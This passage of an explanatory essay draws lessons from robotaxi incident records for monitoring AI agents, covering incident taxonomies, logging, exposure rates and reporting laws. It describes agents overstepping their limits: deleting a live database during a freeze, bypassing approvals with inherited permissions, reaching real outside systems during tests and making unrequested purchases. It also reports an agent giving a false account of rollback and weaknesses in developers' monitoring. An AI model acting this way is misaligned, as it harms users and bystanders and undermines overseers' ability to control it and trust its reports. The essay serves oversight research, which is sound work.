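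These efforts could weaken California's rules as well as spread them. On July 22, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress for a voluntary pilot program that could override state laws to avoid a "patchwork". Depending on how Congress wrote the law, companies that joined might no longer have to meet California's deadlines.

### Courtesy and draft standard IEEE P3474

Some expectations don't fit this kind of rule. For example, when two cars meet on a street with room for only one, a considerate driver pulls in beside a driveway. A rule could require the car with the nearer gap to give way within five seconds. But five seconds would be too long if the other driver had already stopped to wait, and a child standing in the driveway would make it unsafe to pull in that quickly. No official is there to time the drivers, and perhaps neither has broken a law.

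According to Tandon and colleagues, draft standard P3474 from the engineering association IEEE proposes measuring whether people find a vehicle's behavior understandable and predictable in representative scenarios, such as an unclear right of way or an encounter with a pedestrian. It would complement the SAE definitions, which cover operating limits and fallback stops but not whether people nearby could have anticipated the stop.

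Suppose researchers wanted to measure how well an automated car matches drivers' expectations. They could show 100 drivers a video of the car at a four-way stop, pause it and ask whether the car will go next. If 85 expect it to go and it waits, it has matched the expectations of only 15. At another junction, the drivers might split evenly, and then neither choice could score above 50. The car's score would mean little until the researchers had also tested human drivers in the same scenes.

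The test would also fit Drivership's normative expectations better if it asked people what a car *should* do rather than what it will do. Most people may predict that a car will roll through a stop sign, and scoring cars against that prediction would reward breaking the law. Answers about what a car should do could still vary between cities.

A score of this kind can't support a citation for one awkward moment at a junction, but it could inform the decision to let a fleet onto the road. California already requires applicants for a deployment permit to describe their safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicles are safe. The California DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it asks companies to explain which standards and practices they used. A company could include results from P3474 scenarios, but the rules don't require them.

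## What carries over to monitoring AI agents

Researchers can film an automated car at a junction and ask drivers what they expect it to do. This is much harder with an AI agent, an AI system that takes several steps toward a user's goal with some independence, because often nobody is watching while it does tasks such as repairing a company's software, sorting someone's email or booking a delivery. If agents also break expectations in ways that better detection would not have prevented, the people who monitor them could avoid repeating some of the gaps in the vehicle record.

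### Whether software agents fail in similar ways

The broadest evidence comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched two public collections of AI incidents, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incident Database, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They searched by product name, tag and title, and had 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They checked each one against its news sources and excluded 255, mostly because no deployed agent was involved or because the failure did not arise between an agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents. Two of the researchers independently screened 50 candidates, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.85.

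The researchers checked 280 of the 2,775 records that the search had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the study. If that share holds for all 2,775, the search missed about 230 relevant incidents and found roughly three-quarters of the total. All 23 fit the existing categories.

Wang and colleagues sorted the incidents into 12 kinds of failure across three stages, and one incident can count under several kinds. They also divided the incidents by the agent's autonomy. A person takes part in each contribution a low-autonomy agent makes, while a high-autonomy agent works by itself between a person's instructions or approvals.

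| Stage | Kind of failure | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the work | Unclear agent role | 63 | 25 |
| During the work | Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 |
| During the work | Limited visibility | 19 | 19 |
| During the work | Insufficient control | 45 | 36 |
| During the work | Going beyond the request | 170 | 91 |
| When something is wrong | Undetected failure | 114 | 38 |
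| When something is wrong | No time to intervene | 6 | 54 |
| When something is wrong | Failed stop or handoff | 25 | 17 |
| When something is wrong | No effective repair | 22 | 20 |
| Over time | Drift in behavior | 43 | 13 |
| Over time | Overextended authority | 16 | 28 |
| Over time | Unhealthy dependency | 49 | 5 |

All 12 categories appear at both levels of autonomy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is partly a result of their method, because 65 percent of the incidents they used to build the categories were low-autonomy. Many of those low-autonomy incidents involve chatbots that gave false information, which has little in common with a robotaxi in front of a fire engine. The counts are also based on news reports, so they can't show how often agents fail.

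Some of the high-autonomy cases are much more like the vehicle incidents. A director at Meta watched an agent delete her email and couldn't stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had deleted more than 200 messages. She regained control from outside the normal interface, much as the police officer in Austin apparently did by getting into the Waymo car.

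Agents also harm people who never used them. While exploring a gym's booking system, one agent removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore the place. That member had no connection to the agent or its user, just as a patient has no connection to the robotaxi blocking their ambulance.

The 12 categories mostly describe what people could see, stop or undo. They don't separate an agent that misread its surroundings from one that read them correctly and acted badly, so we have to look at individual cases to tell which happened.

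### A deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's coding agent. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning nothing in the live system should change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, along with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

When Lemkin questioned the agent, its replies included an apology and an explanation that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. They also included the incorrect claim that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and The Stack noted that Replit's documentation had described rollbacks as covering database changes.

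We can apply the working test here by treating the database, the files and the instructions as the scene. If the empty results led the agent to treat the database as already empty, accurate results might have prevented the deletion, which would make the deletion a perception error. But Lemkin had repeatedly told the agent to change nothing, whether or not the database was empty. An agent that obeyed the freeze would have done no damage even if it was wrong about what the database contained.

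An expectation failure therefore seems more likely, but we can't determine the cause without the session log. The log could show what the queries returned and whether the freeze was still in the model's input when it issued the command. The agent's own explanation can't settle this, because it was generated after the event and at least one of the agent's other replies was false. A company writing a crash narrative has a similar conflict of interest, but it can at least consult the logs.

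### The Kiro outage

Amazon Web Services had an outage in December 2025 that Amazon and the press explain differently. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system used by customers, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The outage lasted 13 hours, according to The Standard, which relayed the report, and affected parts of mainland China, according to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026).

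Amazon blamed the outage on "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls". It said the outage affected only a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI a "coincidence". Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. It also denied the newspaper's claim that there had been a second outage.

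Both explanations could be right. Misconfigured access explains why the agent could delete the environment, but not why it tried to. An engineer with the same access could have deleted it too, though most would think hard before deleting a live system to fix a bug.

This incident is undetermined under the working test, because neither Amazon nor the press has reported what the agent took the environment to be. If the agent had identified it as live and in use, deleting it was an expectation failure. If the agent had mistaken it for a disposable test copy, a correct label would probably have prevented the outage. The test does not cover the misconfigured access.

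The agent's access still matters for monitoring. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon normally required two people to approve such a change, but the agent bypassed the second approval because it had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions. Amazon has since added mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

### What to record

US regulators built their vehicle records around collisions, so the records leave out most cases of vehicles blocking ambulances. A record of agent incidents that only counted cases of damage would have a similar gap. Suppose a coding agent makes 40 changes to a system during a change freeze. The first 39 are minor edits, such as reformatting a file, and the fortieth deletes a database. A damage-based record would include only the deletion, and the company would seem to have had no warning. Waymo's engineers found the cause of the school bus violations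 without waiting for a car to hit a child, because they were tracking the violations.

Developers can miss minor violations even when they look for them. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a sabotage risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR found low-severity misbehavior that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment.

Recording everything has drawbacks too. California abandoned its disengagement counts partly because companies reported so many routine events. A company could automatically log one line for each action that breaks an explicit instruction or exceeds the agent's permissions. People would write a full account only when there was damage, a repeated pattern or an effect on an outsider. Amazon says it already reviews operational errors "irrespective of customer impact", so this is feasible for at least some large companies.

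The log should also contain the instruction that was in force. One of Waymo's November recalls followed a collision in which a car seems to have stopped obeying an officer once something hid the officer from view. An agent can similarly lose an instruction, because language models work from a limited amount of text. In a long session, the software running the model may shorten or drop earlier messages, including a freeze instruction. If the log shows which instructions were still in the model's text, a reviewer can tell whether the agent lost an instruction or still had it and disobeyed.

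Who gave an instruction matters as much as what it said. Wang and colleagues describe a financial company's agent that exported 45,000 customer records after someone phrased the request as routine administration. The agent may have understood the request but misjudged whether the sender was entitled to the data, much as a car might obey a passerby who waves it through a junction. The log should name the sender, what that person had the authority to order, and whose access the agent was using. In the Kiro case, a record of whose access was used would have shown that the agent was acting with an engineer's permissions but without the engineer's judgment.

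### Reports from people outside

Firefighters and a school district found many of the robotaxi failures, though they weren't customers of the companies. People affected by an AI agent are less able to report problems because they may not know an agent was involved. A robotaxi has a license plate, but an agent often acts through its user's account and leaves the same traces a person would. In 2020, a bot posted comments on Reddit for about a week, and readers took it for a human before an engineer identified it.

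Agents that act on other people's systems should carry an identifier that points to the company responsible, and that company should accept complaints from people who have no account with it. The company also has to answer promptly, which Waymo did not always do for San Francisco's dispatchers during the 2025 power outage.

Public collections can't fill this gap by themselves. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one collection, 16 in the other and only six in both. The overlap method gives a rough total:

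estimated total = (20 × 16) / 6 ≈ 53

Together, the two collections hold 30 different incidents of this kind and may be missing about 23 more. The number missing is probably higher, because both collections rely on news reports, but it could be lower if differently worded titles hid some matches.

### Exposure and fixes

For most robotaxi failures, nobody has published how many chances the cars had to fail. Tests of AI agents can supply the equivalent number for agents. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on a cybersecurity exercise with Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

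That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent if the runs were independent. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off, so the figure is a poor guide to everyday use.

Searching a large number of transcripts can also give false assurance if the search leaves some out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a group of transcripts of runs with internet access, which included the fourth. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

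A useful rate would divide the four cases found in 481 million transcripts by the number of runs in which the agent could have reached somebody else's system. The first stage of the scan, which looked for signs of internet access, flagged only 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 percent. Counting the rest makes the problem look rarer, just as counting quiet suburban miles would make a robotaxi's problems with ambulances look rarer.

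These cases also show how the working test applies to agents. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. A model that mistook a real company's system for part of the simulation made something like a perception error. If a model realized the system was real but continued, it committed an expectation failure.

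Exposure matters most for judging a fix. After the agent deleted the database, Replit's chief executive announced an automatic separation between development and live databases, better rollbacks and a planning-only mode. The separation is a strong measure because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent weighs a prohibition typed into a prompt against its other instructions. Waymo's software had a similar weakness when it weighed a school bus's stop arm against the risk of blocking the bus.

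Counting deleted databases would be a bad test of Replit's fix, because with the databases separated, the agent could break a freeze as often as before and damage only the development copy. Waymo's cars likewise stopped entering closed freeway lanes when the company took them off freeways, but that didn't correct the software. To find out whether the agent's conduct had improved, Replit would have to count its attempts to change a frozen system, per session with a freeze in force, before and after the update, and restart the count with each new model.

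### Shared faults and safe stops

Robotaxis that run the same software tend to fail together, and so do agents. Lovable, a tool that builds websites and apps, produced a login check with reversed logic, which blocked authorized users and admitted unauthorized ones. More than 170 applications went online with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records, according to Wang and colleagues.

With agents, the shared part can be harder to spot, because one language model may run inside products from many companies. A coding agent deleted the database and backups of the company PocketOS in about nine seconds. That agent and the one that removed the gym member from the waiting list both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The shared model doesn't show that the two incidents had a common cause, but it is a reason to check, and a record that listed only the products would omit it.

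A company that runs many agents should also watch for the same violation or request for help appearing across customers at once. Waymo added an alert of this kind after its cars' requests overwhelmed its remote assistants. The people who approve agents' actions may respond to a surge of requests by approving them without reading, which would be worse than a delay.

Stopping an agent is not always safe either. Kiro reportedly planned to delete an environment and then recreate it, so halting it between the two steps would have left customers without the service. An Australian telecommunications company's agent kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it would not have called back the technicians already on the road.

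For each kind of task, someone has to work out in advance where the agent can stop and what it must finish or undo first. They also need to test the stop command from the devices people will use, since the one sent from the Meta director's phone failed. In the PocketOS case, no stop command would have arrived in time. Protection had to come from the agent's permissions, but its access token, which was meant for managing web domains, also allowed it to delete live data.

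### A sample record

The following incident is invented. A delivery company uses an agent to book loading bays at a warehouse that it shares with other companies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | October 8, 9:14 to 9:25 a.m. |
| Agent | Product name and version, and the name and version of its language model |
| Task | "Get our truck unloaded before 11" |
| Human involvement | 14 actions since the user's last message, with no approval step for cancellations |
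| Instruction in force | "No changes to today's bookings before noon" |
| Who gave it | The warehouse manager, who controls all the bays |
| User's authority | The delivery company's own bookings only |
| Did the agent have the instruction? | Yes, it was in the text the model received at 9:12 |
| What the agent had identified | The 10 a.m. booking, correctly listed as another company's |
| What it did | Canceled that booking and took the slot |
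| Access used | The user's account, which still had administrator rights from an earlier project |
| People affected | The other company's driver, who has never used the agent |
| Damage | None, because the manager restored the booking at 9:25 |
| First report | The other company's dispatcher, by phone |
| Stop | Ordered at 9:20 and effective at 9:21, with one booking left half changed |
| Related incidents | Three other customers on the same day, with the same version |
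| Exposure | Six violations in 2,400 sessions that month with a warehouse notice in force |
| Classification | Expectation failure |
| Fix | The booking system rejects changes while a notice is in force |
| Follow-up | Count attempted changes in the next 2,400 such sessions |

The classification depends on two log entries, which show that the agent had the manager's notice and had correctly identified whose booking it was canceling. Without them, the record would support only "undetermined".

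The violation rate before the fix was one in 400 sessions. If the next 1,200 sessions contained no attempts, the upper bound on the new rate would be three in 1,200, which is still one in 400. Halving that bound would take 2,400 sessions without an attempt. Even that estimate is optimistic, because four of the six violations happened on one day and so were probably not independent.

Existing collections lack much of this. Wang and colleagues used two, and neither records how autonomously the agent was working, how many actions followed the last human input, whether there was an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result or who suffered the harm. Basic facts can also be wrong. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a public incident monitor, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. The entry's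 explanation is AI-generated and dated only a day after Lemkin posted about the deletion, so it may be out of date. Records should have room for dated corrections.

### What AI developers must report

Since January 2026, California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has required developers of the largest AI models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report "critical safety incidents". They must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

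The definition is narrow. It covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its internal parameters, but only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The Replit and Kiro incidents fall far short of this definition.

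One part of the definition does not require harm, and it is the closest the law comes to recording harmless violations. A developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents, which the federal crash order for vehicles doesn't provide for. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's is optional. A developer's report must include four items: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. It doesn't have to include the instruction, exposure or software version. A developer that learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to, so an omission like the one in Cruise's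 first crash reports could remain.

Researchers will see almost none of this. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only a yearly summary of anonymized totals. The studies of robotaxi crashes depended on individual forms that outsiders could read, recode and criticize, which won't be possible with totals.

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to document such incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay".

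Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty, phased in later, for providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. They must report an incident within 15 days, or within ten days if someone has died and two if it disrupted critical infrastructure. A general coding agent would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

Both laws put most of the duty on the developer of the model or system. But Wang and colleagues think the form a failure takes depends heavily on how the agent is set up, including its permissions and approval steps. A business that gives an ordinary coding agent too much access may not have to report anything under either law. The federal crash order, by contrast, covers companies that operate automated vehicles as well as those that make them.

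### What developers publish

Developers also publish their own assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning behavior that departs from what the developer intended. An appendix describes how Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of the models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

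The reviewers' most important finding for monitoring came from examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A redacted crash narrative can likewise give readers too much confidence.

Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and they changed none of their conclusions.

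METR had much more access to non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which followed in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted parts. Incident records would benefit from the same rule, because readers would at least know when something important was missing. SB 53 requires something similar for developers' published safety documents, but not for incident reports.

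A record can also change before any outsider asks for it. According to press reports that Fortune (2026) summarizes, internal Amazon documents prepared for a meeting originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause. The deletion may have been an honest correction, and a reviewer could judge whether it was if incident records kept their earlier versions.

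### Where the comparison breaks down

A robotaxi that stops on a public road is visible to everyone behind it, and bystanders' videos have corrected or prompted official accounts. An AI agent may do its damage inside one company's systems, where only that company can see the failure and has a reason not to report it. Reports from outsiders will therefore catch a smaller share of agents' failures than of robotaxis'. They are still worth collecting for agents that send messages, make bookings or change other people's records, because those people may be the only ones who notice.

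Agents are easier to monitor than cars in another respect. Much of what an agent receives and does is text or computer commands, so a log can record the exact instruction and action. Anthropic could use one of its own models to review millions of flagged transcripts, while a robotaxi company has to reconstruct a scene from camera and lidar data. Logging instructions and authority should therefore work better for agents than for cars. But the logs may contain people's emails, medical details or trade secrets, which makes them hard to publish. A neutral reviewer could read them in private and release only the counts and classifications.

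Driving also has old rules that almost everyone knows, such as what a school bus's stop arm means. People disagree about what an agent may do without being asked. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. Wang and colleagues count this as going beyond the request, and the journalist plainly hadn't wanted the purchase, but another user might have been annoyed to get only a list of prices.

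Where there is no settled norm, whether an agent has broken an expectation is partly a matter of taste. Monitoring could sensibly begin with explicit instructions, access limits and other people's property, where people are less likely to disagree. Wang and colleagues' two coders reached a kappa of 0.89 on whether an agent had gone beyond its request, which suggests that trained readers can agree. But both had spent more than 16 rounds revising the definitions, so people new to the scheme would probably agree less.

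Agents do many different jobs, so there is no obvious equivalent of a mile. A "session" could be one question or a week of programming, so an overall failure rate for agents would mean very little. Exposure counts can still work for narrow situations, such as sessions with a freeze in force or requests to delete live data.

People also attack agents far more deliberately than they attack robotaxis. The worst prank in the vehicle record sent about 50 cars to a dead-end street, while attackers have tricked agents into handing over money and customer records. A detailed public account of a weakness could help the next attacker, so some records should stay private until the weakness is fixed. Companies could use this as an excuse to keep records secret permanently, but a set release date would make that harder.

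Cars and agents may differ most in what happens after someone finds a problem. When Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes, California restricted the company's permit. Most agents need no permit, and anyone with a suitable computer can run one on a freely available model without a company seeing the logs. Checking incidents after a fix is just as informative for agents as for cars, but there may be no regulator able to act on the result. For now, pressure on makers may have to come from business customers, who can refuse to give an agent access to live systems until its maker supplies records like the one above.
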